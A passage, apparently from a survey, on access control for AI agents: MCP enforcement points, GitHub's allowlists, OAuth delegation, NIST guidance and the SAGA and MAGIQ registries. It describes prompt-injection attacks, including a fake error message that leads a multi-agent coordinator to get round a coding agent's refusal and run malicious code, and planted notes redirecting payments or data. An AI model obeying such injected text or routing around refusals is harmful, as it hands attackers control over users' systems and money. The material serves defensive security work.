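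*AgentGuardian* (2026) offers another way to save work, a system that learns access policies, which people can then read and edit. The system also checks the order of an agent's calls. Whoever or whatever writes a policy, people are more likely to notice if it is too strict, because work stops. A policy that is too loose appears to work until an attacker finds the gap.

### What an enforcement point needs

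An enforcement point is where software applies the rules to a call. Security engineers have long called it a reference monitor if it meets three requirements: every request must pass through it, nothing it controls can alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

Language models are a poor fit for the third requirement because nobody can inspect a model and determine how it will respond to every input. Progent and FORGE decide whether to allow each call without using a model. AgentGuard's optional model-based check may catch attacks that no rule anticipates, but it can't offer the same assurance as Progent and FORGE.

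FORGE also needs accurate records. If it fails to record that an agent read a confidential file, the email rule will permit the leak even though FORGE checks every email. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on both complete checking and accurate records.

### Four places for the check

A permission check has the most information when it runs in the agent's own framework, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. A check there can cover built-in tools and trace how earlier results may have influenced a call. FORGE and one version of Progent run their checks in the framework. But code that opens a network connection directly can avoid FORGE's checks. The check may also run on the same machine as an agent that can write files and execute programs, so the company must keep the agent from changing it. AgentGuard moves the decision to a separate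 server, which protects the rules, but the client still carries out the decision, so someone who altered the client could make it ignore a refusal.

The host can refuse to start an unapproved MCP server. Unlike checks on individual calls, this also prevents line jumping by that server. The weakness of this approach is that the host often runs on the user's own computer, where the user can change its files.

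A gateway runs separately from the agent and checks calls on their way to the tools. If it can read the amount in a payment request, it can enforce the €5,000 limit for every agent that uses it. The second version of Progent is such a proxy. Users redirect the agent's connections to it without changing the agent's code, but it can't check calls to built-in tools that don't use those connections. A company must also block other network routes to its tools, or an agent could bypass the gateway.

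The tool's server is the most dependable place to enforce a payment limit because it receives every request for its tool, including requests from unregistered agents. But the payment server has no record that the agent has just read a suspicious document through another server, so it can't enforce most rules about combinations of tool calls. Enforcement at the server also doesn't protect against tool squatting, since the operator of a malicious server has no reason to restrict it.

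A company will often need checks in several of these places, and then has to keep their rules consistent. Microsoft observes that companies already scatter their controls across system prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines. Its Agent Control Specification proposes a single portable file that defines where, when and how an agent's policies apply. Checks in the right places still have to enforce those policies.

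### GitHub's registry-only setting

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how difficult enforcement in the host can be. It works in editors such as VS Code, which acts as the MCP host. If a company enters the address of its own registry and chooses "Registry only", VS Code blocks servers not in the registry. Under the default setting, "Allow all", the registry is only a list of recommended servers.

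VS Code checks a local server against the registry by name, so a developer can bypass the check by editing a configuration file. For example, if the registry lists a server called invoice-reader, the developer can make the entry with that name start a different program, and VS Code will run it. GitHub acknowledged this limitation in *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), written for the test version of the editor, and promised stricter checks of commands, arguments and environment variables that October.

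The limitation remained when the setting reached the stable version of VS Code. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* advised companies with strict security requirements to register only remote servers, because VS Code checked both their names and addresses. GitHub's documentation page *MCP private registry enforcement* makes no exception for remote servers and describes all enforcement as matching by name or ID, which users can bypass by editing configuration files. GitHub still offers the setting as a preview but no longer recommends it for restricting access.

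GitHub now recommends a central settings file that users cannot override. Since August 2026, companies can use this file to allow or deny remote servers by address and local servers by exact command and arguments, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). Administrators can still list servers by name, but GitHub calls this a convenience and not a security control, because users can rename servers. If a configuration is malformed or Copilot can't verify it, Copilot blocks the server. Denials take precedence over approvals. A sample in Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* allows every server under one web address except one that it blocks.

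The newer lists apply only in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code, so a developer could still run an unapproved server through another program. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the settings when a user signs in and refreshes them hourly. So a new ban may take up to an hour to reach someone already working. Matching the exact command doesn't stop a rug pull if the command downloads the latest version of a package. Because the lists cover whole servers, a company that approves its payment server must enforce the €5,000 limit somewhere else.

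Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* explains that the coding agent similarly applies approval to a package's name, not to a particular release. If a machine can't reach the registry, Amp blocks every MCP server that the machine would start. This keeps unapproved servers out during a failure, but developers also lose their approved tools.

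## Credentials and delegation from one agent to another

A payment server can enforce a €5,000 limit on the finance agent only if it can identify which agent is calling. It usually does this with a token, a piece of signed text that the agent attaches to each request. When the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent also needs a token, and the company has to decide how much of the user's authority that token grants.

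### What a token contains

Suppose Ana, an accountant, asks an agent to list her unpaid invoices. At 10:00 the company's login server might issue a token with these contents:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | login.company.example | Names the server that created and signed the token |
| Subject | ana | Names the person the agent is working for |
| Actor | invoice-agent | Names the holder, the agent that may use the token |
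| Audience | invoices.company.example | Names the only server that should accept it |
| Scope | invoices:read | Lists the permitted actions |
| Expiry | 10:10 | Sets the time when the token stops working |

The invoice server checks the signature and compares the fields with the request. It refuses any attempt to pay an invoice, and from 10:10 it refuses every request.

If a token only allows reading invoices on one server and expires after ten minutes, someone who copies it from a log can use it for ten minutes at most, and for about five on average if the theft happens at a random moment in that period. Someone who steals an ordinary API key can use all its permissions until somebody notices the theft and cancels the key. But a program can download thousands of invoices in five minutes, so against an automated attack a narrow scope may help more than a short lifetime.

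The login server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that Ana doesn't have to log in every ten minutes. A thief who steals the refresh token can often keep getting new access tokens too, so the refresh token needs stronger protection than the access tokens.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), companies often leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to the client's public key. The client signs a proof for each request with the matching private key, so a thief needs that key as well as the token. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project listed a DPoP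 specification among its unfinished work.

### An OAuth authorization in MCP

MCP issues tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. In MCP, the client wants access, the MCP server holds the tools or data, and an authorization server logs the user in and issues the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

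1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of its authorization details. It should also name the scope the client needs, such as files:read.
2. The client fetches the details, which identify the authorization server, and then fetches that server's own description. It records the authorization server's identifier.
3. If the client has no ID at this authorization server yet, it obtains one.
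4. The client generates a secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a value derived from the secret, the scope and the address of the MCP server.
5. The user logs in and approves the request.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, if it follows the recommendation, its own identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one from step 2 and stops if they differ.
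7. The client sends the code, the secret and the MCP server's address to the authorization server, which returns an access token. Another program that intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
8. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token names it as the audience.

The check in step 8 stops a malicious server from taking a token it receives and using it at an honest one. MCP servers also must not forward a client's token to other services. If the invoice server needs data from a bank, it must obtain a separate token for the bank.

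An agent may start with permission to read files and later need to write one. The server then replies that the token's scope is insufficient and names the missing permission, files:write, and the client can ask the user for a new token. The client is supposed to request its earlier permissions along with the new one so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. Adding permissions only when they are needed limits what the first token allows, but a client that works for weeks will tend to accumulate them unless someone resets them.

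Authorization in MCP is still optional, and the procedure covers only servers reached over the web. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from the local environment, often as an API key.

### From November 2024 to July 2026

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authorization framework. South and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the protocol handled communication and, optionally, access controls, but not broader identity management. The authorization part of the specification has since been revised four times.

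| Version | Main change | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; no common authorization procedure | Developers built their own or did without |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 framework | The worked example had the MCP server issue its own tokens |
| June 2025 | MCP servers point to an authorization server; clients must name the server a token is for | The specification recommended letting unknown clients register themselves |
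| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a metadata document; users can grant scopes step by step | Self-registration still available |
| July 2026 | Clients check the authorization server's identifier; self-registration deprecated | Authorization still optional; no standard identity for agents |

In June 2025, Model Context Protocol began requiring clients to name the server they want a token for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens. Before that, a malicious server could direct a client to an honest company's authorization server and might receive a token that the company's other servers would accept. The rule gives full protection only if the authorization server writes the name into the token, but clients must send the name whether or not the authorization server supports this.

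The identifier check addresses a "mix-up" attack, in which a client that deals with several authorization servers sends one server's code to another. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this attack is more common in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers. The protection is partial because an authorization server is encouraged but not required to include its identifier in step 6. If the identifier is missing and the server has never announced that it sends one, the client continues without it. The maintainers expect to make the identifier mandatory in a later version.

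### Who decides which clients may connect

Step 3 of the procedure matters most to an administrator because it determines which programs can request tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three methods for this step.

| Method | How the client gets its ID | What the administrator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Someone enters the client at the authorization server in advance | Which clients can ask for a token |
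| Dynamic registration | The client submits its own details and receives an ID automatically | Little, apart from switching the method off |
| Metadata document | The client's ID is the web address of a file that describes it | Which web domains to trust, if the authorization server checks |

Pre-registration works like the administrator-run registry that Narajala and colleagues designed, since a client can't begin until someone has registered it. But the number of registrations grows quickly. Twenty clients that each use thirty authorization servers would need 600.

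Dynamic registration removes that work, but also most of the control. The authorization server receives only what the client submits, including a name that the client's developer chose. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the method as deprecated, but authorization servers can still offer it, and the project's policy allows at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. An administrator who wants to exclude unknown clients should therefore check that dynamic registration is off.

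The client's developer publishes a metadata document, a small file at an address such as app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json. The authorization server fetches the file and confirms that the ID in it exactly matches the file's address and that the file lists the return address to which the one-time code will go. An administrator can accept clients from a few trusted domains without entering each client individually. This domain check is optional, and a server that skips it will accept any client whose developer has a website.

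Control of a domain is also weaker evidence of identity for desktop programs than for web services. The specification's sample file lists return addresses on the user's computer and requires no key or password from the client. Another program on that computer could present the same ID and wait for the code at the same address. Clients can instead prove their identity with a private key, which works best when the key is stored on a server rather than in a program that anyone can download.

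All three methods identify an application. If the same desktop application runs Ana's invoice agent and a colleague's travel agent, both can appear under one client ID. Telling them apart requires an identity for each agent, such as the agent_id in Narajala and colleagues' design.

### Sign-in through the employer

In the standard Model Context Protocol procedure, each employee decides whether to connect a client to a server. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization gives that decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to log in to email and other work software. The protocol's maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026.

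It works by exchanging one token for another. Ana signs in to the MCP host with her company account. The client then asks the identity provider for a grant to use a particular MCP server, and the provider checks Ana's groups, her role and any other conditions the administrator has set. If she passes, the provider issues a signed grant called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). The client sends this grant to the MCP server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token. Ana doesn't see a separate consent page for the server. The administrator can also map scopes at this stage, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so the company can limit what the token allows as well as who gets one.

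The arrangement lets an administrator grant and withdraw access in one place. Without it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, a company has to revoke a departing employee's access at every service separately. The arrangement also makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Claude and VS Code were among the first clients. Supporting servers include those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear.

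The identity provider decides whether Ana's client may connect, but it takes no part in the calls that follow. Its log records that the client received a grant for the finance server on Tuesday morning, but not that an agent then paid eleven invoices. Without consent pages, an overly permissive policy also applies to every employee in the group at once, and none of them is asked to confirm it.

### Permissions along a chain

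So far the chain has had one agent. Now Ana asks a coordinating agent to settle her department's small invoices. The coordinator passes the job to a payment agent that serves the whole company, and the payment agent calls the finance server. Each has different permissions, and the coordinator limits this task to payments of €2,000 or less.

| | Read invoices | Pay an invoice | Read salaries | Delete invoices |
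|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Up to €10,000 | Yes | No |
| Coordinating agent | Yes | Up to €5,000 | No | No |
| Payment agent | Yes | Up to €20,000 | No | Yes |
| Finance server | Yes | Up to €15,000 | Yes | Yes |
| This task | Yes | Up to €2,000 | No | No |
| **Effective permission** | **Yes** | **Up to €2,000** | **No** | **No** |

In a safe design, the payment agent may do only what every row allows. If *U*, *C*, *S*, *T* and *D* are the sets of actions permitted to the user, the coordinator, the sub-agent, the tool and the delegated task, the effective permission is their intersection:

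*E* = *U* ∩ *C* ∩ *S* ∩ *T* ∩ *D*

For a numerical limit, the intersection is the lowest figure in the column. Adding another agent to the chain can shrink *E* but can't enlarge it. So if the payment agent holds no other credentials, an attacker who takes it over while it works for Ana gets at most what the coordinator passed on.

That last condition often fails because companies set up agents in one of two simpler ways. The payment agent may use its own permissions for everyone, or Ana may give it her full token. The table compares the results for four requests.

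| Request | Payment agent's own permissions | Ana's full token | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,500 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay €8,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Read salaries | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete an invoice | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The payment agent can delete an invoice on Ana's behalf if it uses its own permissions, even though she isn't allowed to delete it herself. If it uses her full token instead, it can read salaries, which have nothing to do with its job, and the server's log will record that Ana read them.

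Strict intersection can block legitimate requests. Suppose a planning agent asks a payroll agent to calculate the average salary in a department. The payroll agent is allowed to read individual salaries, but the planning agent is not, so the intersection rules out the calculation. The company would have to offer a separate tool that returns only averages and give both agents permission to use it.

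Intersecting permissions also doesn't cap total spending, since several sub-agents could each make payments up to the limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called Bounded Agents that would address this by tracking a budget, along with scopes and the session's history.

### How the permissions get narrower

Agents can narrow permissions by returning to the authorization server at every link. Under RFC 8693, an internet standard for token exchange, the coordinator can submit its own token and request a new one for the payment agent. The new token can name Ana as the subject and the payment agent as the actor. It can also list the agents that acted earlier, but under the standard this list is only a record, and servers are not to base access decisions on it. So the authorization server has to work out the intersection before it issues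 the token. The finance server won't repeat the calculation, and the standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one.

Alternatively, the coordinator can itself restrict a token's permissions. Some credentials let any holder add a restriction but use cryptography to prevent anyone from removing one. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, this keeps further delegation from expanding the original permissions. The survey also notes that a language model may choose which permissions to delegate. A coordinator that misjudges a task could then pass on all of its permissions, and the signature would still be valid.

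Ordinary scopes are too coarse for Ana's example, since "payments:write" doesn't specify an amount. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a newer OAuth extension that can specify the details of a permission, such as a payment's amount and recipient. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard that would carry the details of the original authorization through a chain of people and agents so that each gets no more access than it should. The ID-JAG and the WIMSE standards group's work on identities for programs that run across several systems are also still in development.

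MCP has no standard method for such chains yet. According to its November 2026 roadmap, MCP's authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time," but the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent, or one that starts sub-agents that should have less authority than it does. Existing servers work around this with pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. A new working group is to develop agent identities and delegation, partly with token exchange and the ID-JAG. The next version of the specification is due on March 30, 2027, with no firm commitment to include this work.

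### Separate identities for the user and the agent

South and colleagues proposed a more explicit form of delegation in January 2025, built on OAuth and the related login standard, OpenID Connect. Their design uses three tokens. A user ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, limits and connections to other systems. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service that trusts the login provider can check all three before it lets the agent in.

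The separation matters even when nobody is attacking. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's diagnostic agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials that don't describe its limitations. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's capabilities and gives it access to every record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard note that it did not use all the available information. The doctor overlooks the note. If the agent had presented a token specifying that it couldn't process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

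South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks ("draft a financial report") and limiting its resources (this folder, that database). They recommend resource limits as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language. For example, a user might write that the agent can use the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal rule that denies access to "financials2023", and the user corrects and approves it. The paper leaves open how reliably models make such translations. If the model overlooks a second financial folder, a user who doesn't know about that folder won't notice the omission.

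South and colleagues also considered verifiable credentials, signed statements that a person or agent can present without going through a single login provider. An agent could then reveal only the facts a service needs. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew a token, revoke it and restrict it to one recipient, and developers would have to rebuild these for verifiable credentials. They expect a mixture of the two approaches to be the most practical.

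### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so it could store usage statistics there. The same directory contained the company's billing file. A user who had no access to that file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. The intersection rule would have prevented the damage because the user had no permission to write to the file. It also stops the smart-lock attack that Ji and colleagues demonstrated, because the web-search agent has no permission to use the lock.

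OAuth itself can produce a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP servers that act as proxies for another company's service. The proxy uses one client ID at that service for all its users. Once a user has approved the proxy, a cookie in their browser can make the service skip the consent page next time. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy through dynamic registration and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service recognizes the proxy and the cookie and skips the consent page, and the resulting authorization code goes to the attacker. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each new client before contacting the service.

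### Trusted agents that follow false reports

Intersecting permissions gives much less protection when the user really has the misused permission. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked the open-source multi-agent frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The attackers controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to open.

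In the simplest version, the user asks for the contents of a file, and the coordinator sends a file-reading agent to get them. The file contains a fake error message followed by malicious code. The message claims that the file can be viewed only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this error to the coordinator as it would any other. Still trying to complete the user's request, the coordinator tells a code-running agent to execute the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer. Because the instruction comes from a trusted agent, the code-running agent has no obvious reason to question its origin.

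When the attack came through a web page, it succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the framework and the type of coordinator. These figures are approximate, because the results for individual models give somewhat higher averages for AutoGen. Older prompt-injection texts, which just order an agent to do something harmful, almost never worked on the same systems. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of both. All have long since been replaced, so the rates don't indicate how often the attack would succeed today.

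How the attacks succeeded is more relevant to current systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on it often did after a false error report. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the attack program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. Using a safe model for every agent didn't make the system safe, because the coordinator tried to get around refusals and errors.

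Registration and valid tokens wouldn't have stopped this attack, because every agent was genuine and did work that the system allowed. The intersection of permissions might not have stopped it either, because users can normally run programs on their own computers, and the code-running agent existed to run them. The only term in the formula that could have stopped the attack is *D*, the permission for the particular task. If the user's request to read one file had produced a token that covered only reading, the code-running agent couldn't have run anything. But if the coordinator chooses *D* after reading the false error, it will probably ask for permission to execute the file. Something the file can't influence therefore has to set the limit beforehand, as Progent's initial policy does.

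An attacker can still do some harm even when *D* is well chosen. In Ana's example, a supplier's invoice could contain a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. If the payment agent acts on the note, it can send €1,900 to a criminal's account without exceeding anyone's permissions. A rule that restricts payments to known account numbers would prevent this, and a rule about payments that follow untrusted text might too. Intersected permissions would only keep the loss on each payment below €2,000, stop the agent from reading salaries or deleting invoices, and leave a record that the payment agent made the transfer for Ana.

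### NIST's position in 2026

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project is meant to produce a practical guide based on commercially available products, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (*Shaping the future of AI security*). Galluzzo reported in November that the proposal had drawn more than 600 formal responses (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

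*Back to the Future*, which draws on those responses, gives NIST's view in more detail. Each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. People should not share their passwords or other credentials with agents, because the company then can't tell who did what. Tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and restricted to one recipient. NIST also advises against running an agent under an employee's local account, which is common and convenient for programmers, because the agent then acts as the employee with all the employee's access.

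NIST is cautious about relying on people to approve requests. If an agent asks too often, its user learns to click "allow" without reading, and the approval no longer shows that anyone accepted responsibility. An agent can also ask for the user's password through a request for information. NIST considers consumer services harder to secure than company systems because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

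The post argues that most of these problems are old and that standards such as OAuth are a good starting point. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that after an agent receives permission, it can switch tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal. In that case, the reader wrote, every identity and individual authorization is valid, but the work as a whole has gone beyond what the user intended. NIST's guidance still consists of drafts and blog posts, and NIST has promised another post on principles for authorizing agents.

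## Registration by users instead of administrators

Ana's company can limit what her agents do because it runs the login server and employs an administrator. When agents belong to people at different organizations, nobody has that authority over all of them. Suppose Alice's calendar agent has to contact the calendar agent of Carla, who works at another organization, to arrange a meeting. Somebody still has to decide whether the two agents may communicate.

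In *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a central service called the Provider keeps the registry, but each user registers their own agents and decides which other agents may contact them. The researchers, at Northeastern University, designed the system mainly for agents on people's own devices. They built and tested it, and presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2026.

### Registering a person and an agent

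Carla first registers herself, using her email address as her public name and choosing a passphrase. Her computer generates a pair of signing keys. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for keys, then issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to her address. The Provider asks an outside identity service to confirm that she is a real person. If the service confirms it, the Provider stores her certificate and a hash of her passphrase. Without the human check, an agent could open accounts and register copies of itself.

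She can then register her calendar agent:

1. Carla names the agent. Its full ID combines her email address with that name, and she adds the device and network address where others can reach it.
2. Her computer generates keys for encrypted connections, a long-term access key pair and a batch of one-time key pairs.
3. Carla signs the agent's ID, address and long-term public keys, and separately signs each public one-time key.
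4. She writes a contact policy, a list of the agents that may contact hers.
5. She logs in to the Provider and submits the policy, the public keys and the signatures. The private keys stay with the agent.
6. The Provider checks that the ID and address are unique and that the signatures are genuine. It stores the record, signs it and returns the signature as proof of registration.

These checks establish who owns an agent and where it runs. Nobody reviews its model, instructions or purpose, so a criminal who passes the human check can register a malicious agent as easily as Carla registers hers. Carla has to rely on her contact policy to block contact between the two agents.

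### The contact policy

Each rule in the policy contains a pattern of agent IDs and a budget, which is the number of one-time keys that each matching agent may obtain. An asterisk matches anything. Suppose Carla uses the sample policy that Syros and colleagues provide:

| Pattern | Budget |
|---|---|
| alice@company.com:calendar_agent | 15 |
| \*@company.com:calendar_agent | 10 |
| \*@company.com:\* | 25 |
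| bob@mail.com:\* | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The Provider applies the most specific one, which names that exact agent, so the agent may obtain 15 keys. A colleague's calendar agent may obtain 10, the colleague's email agent 25, and each of Bob's agents 100. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

Carla can block an agent by giving it a budget of −1, but a broad block doesn't override a narrower permission. If hackers took over company.com and Carla changed the third rule to −1, Alice's calendar agent could still obtain its 15 keys and every other calendar agent there could obtain 10. Carla would have to change all three rules, whereas one change would be enough in a system where any deny rule overrides every allow rule.

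The budgets also apply to each agent separately, but all agents draw on the same batch of keys. If Carla has uploaded 100 keys, four email agents at company.com could use them all. No new agent could then reach her agent until she uploaded more.

### From a one-time key to a token

A one-time key lets Alice's agent request one access token, which it can then use for several messages. The Syros and colleagues protocol has eight steps:

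1. Alice's agent opens an encrypted connection to the Provider.
2. It asks to contact Carla's agent. The Provider checks Carla's policy and the number of keys that Alice's agent has left. If the request passes, the Provider returns the address and public keys of Carla's agent, along with one one-time key, and reduces the remaining budget by one.
3. Alice's agent checks Carla's signatures on the address and the one-time key.
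4. It connects to Carla's agent, and each agent checks the other's certificate.
5. It sends its own record, the Provider's signature on that record and the one-time key.
6. Carla's agent checks all three, and the two agents compute a shared secret.
7. Carla's agent creates a token, encrypts it with the secret, stores it and sends it to Alice's agent.
8. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request. Carla's agent checks that the token belongs to Alice's agent, hasn't expired and has requests left.

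Step 6 uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives two parties the same secret without either one sending it. In a small example, the base is 5 and the prime is 23. Carla's agent has the private number 3 and publishes the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. Alice's agent has the private number 7 and publishes the remainder for 5⁷, which is 17. Carla's agent then raises 17 to the power 3, Alice's agent raises 10 to the power 7, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 14, which is their shared secret. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could find the secret by trial and error. SAGA uses an elliptic-curve version with 256-bit secrets, which makes trial and error infeasible.

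In SAGA, Carla's agent derives a secret by combining the private half of the one-time key with the long-term public key of Alice's agent. The secret is therefore specific to those two agents and that one-time key.

The token contains a random number, its times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the public access key of Alice's agent. It has no equivalent of an OAuth token's scope, which would specify a task or action, although Syros and colleagues describe tokens as limited to a specific task. Carla's agent can therefore use the token to limit the number of requests from Alice's agent, but not their content. The Provider can't check the content, because the messages in step 8 don't pass through it.

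### Choosing a quota

The maximum number of requests per token, or quota, determines how often Alice's agent must return to the Provider. Syros and colleagues estimate the total delay as

*c* = (*R* + *k*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where *R* is the time for a round trip to the Provider, *k* is the time for cryptographic work, *m* is the number of requests and *Q* is the quota. The brackets mean that the result is rounded up, because the agent needs a whole new token even for one extra request.

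The measured value of *k* is 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 158 milliseconds, which is realistic between Europe and the US West Coast, each token adds 165 milliseconds. An agent that makes 100 requests with a quota of 10 needs ten tokens, for a total delay of 1.65 seconds, or an average of 16.5 milliseconds per request.

| Quota | Tokens for 100 requests | Total delay | Most requests with one token | Most requests with 15 keys |
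|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.5 seconds | 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.65 seconds | 10 | 150 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.33 seconds | 50 | 750 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.165 seconds | 100 | 1,500 |

Raising the quota from 10 to 100 saves about a second and a half over the whole job. But an attacker who takes over Alice's agent just after it receives a token could then send Carla's agent up to 100 requests instead of 10 before needing the Provider again. The attacker could also use the rest of the 15-key budget, unless Carla notices and blocks the agent. With a quota of only 1, Alice's agent would run out of keys after 15 requests and couldn't finish its job.

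The formula leaves out a second limit, the token's expiry time. If an agent sends three requests a day and its tokens last an hour, it may need a new token for every request, whatever the quota.

Blocking Alice's agent at the Provider stops it from getting new keys. Syros and colleagues also write that removing an agent from the contact list stops it from using its existing token. However, the check in step 8 covers only the token's holder, expiry and quota, so Carla's agent would also have to discard its stored copy of the token.

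### Eight simulated attackers

Syros and colleagues built eight malicious agents and ran them against the system.

| Attacker's approach | Response | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Connects without a valid certificate | The receiving agent refuses the connection | Step 4 |
| Presents neither a one-time key nor a token | The receiving agent ends the session | Step 6 |
| Presents an expired or used-up token | The receiving agent ends the session | Step 8 |
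| Presents another agent's signed record as its own | The signature doesn't match the attacker's details | Step 6 |
| Uses a token issued to another agent | The token contains a different agent's key | Step 8 |
| Contacts an agent whose policy excludes it | The Provider withholds the one-time key | Step 2 |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The human check fails | User registration |
| Uses its own valid token | The connection succeeds until the token expires or reaches its quota | Step 8 |

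SAGA blocked seven of the eight attackers and only limited the last, which is the most worrying case because it includes a legitimate agent that someone has taken over. In one of the ordinary tests, an agent searches its owner's inbox for travel expenses and sends them to a colleague's agent. A hijacked agent with a valid token could ask for other emails, and SAGA wouldn't examine the request.

The tests confirm that the software carries out the checks in the design. They are weaker evidence of how it would withstand a determined attacker, because Syros and colleagues assumed that nobody could steal private keys or get past the human check. The result of the seventh case largely follows from that assumption.

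An attacker who copies an agent's private keys can pose as that agent. The attacker then has the same name, contacts and budget as the agent, so they gain no permissions beyond the agent's own.

In their conference slides, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) add that they verified the protocol with ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs that search for flaws in cryptographic protocols. The proofs cover the authenticity of registration and the authenticity and secrecy of messages between agents. The slides list defense against prompt injection as a "non-goal".

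### Contacts that an agent starts

Carla's contact policy restricts who may contact her agent, but not whom her agent may contact. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to send Carla's appointments to a criminal's agent, and the criminal's contact policy admits everyone. If Carla's agent follows the instructions, the Provider will give it a one-time key, because the criminal's policy allows the contact. SAGA therefore protects an agent from unwanted contact better than it protects the owner's data from the agent's mistakes.

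*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of SAGA's designers, addresses part of this problem. It lets a user list the agents that an agent may contact as well as those that may contact it. Users can also limit the number of sessions, the number of messages in each session and the time an agent may spend on a task.

MAGIQ enforces the message limit with a hash chain. For a limit of 50 messages, the agent hashes a secret value 50 times, and its owner signs the final value. With each message, the agent reveals the value one step earlier in the chain, and the recipient hashes it to check that the result matches the value it already has. After 50 messages the chain is used up, and the agent can't extend it without a new signature from its owner.

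This also helps to establish who made a request. In an example from Avizeh and colleagues, a malicious agent asks an honest one to write code that turns out to be part of an attack. The honest agent's owner needs proof of where the request came from, and MAGIQ links each message to its sender.

Registration takes much longer in MAGIQ than in SAGA, because MAGIQ uses signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Generating an agent's keys and registering it takes about 36 seconds on the user's computer, compared with 15 milliseconds in SAGA. Setting up a session requires about 89 kilobytes of data instead of 2.

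### The delay in practice

In SAGA, the Provider takes 194 milliseconds to register a user and 213 milliseconds to register an agent, and each registration happens only once. Syros and colleagues also measured three tasks in which two agents worked together. Calendar agents found a free half-hour and booked a meeting, email agents compiled an expense report, and writing agents with expertise in law and machine learning wrote a blog post. All the agents completed their tasks. The quota was 10, and the agents and the Provider were on three different continents. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

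| Task | Model | Model's time | Network time | SAGA's delay | SAGA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.001 s | 0.791 s | 0.165 s | 0.32% |
| Email | GPT-4.1 | 26.862 s | 1.319 s | 0.165 s | 0.58% |
| Writing | Qwen-2.5 | 363.563 s | 1.319 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

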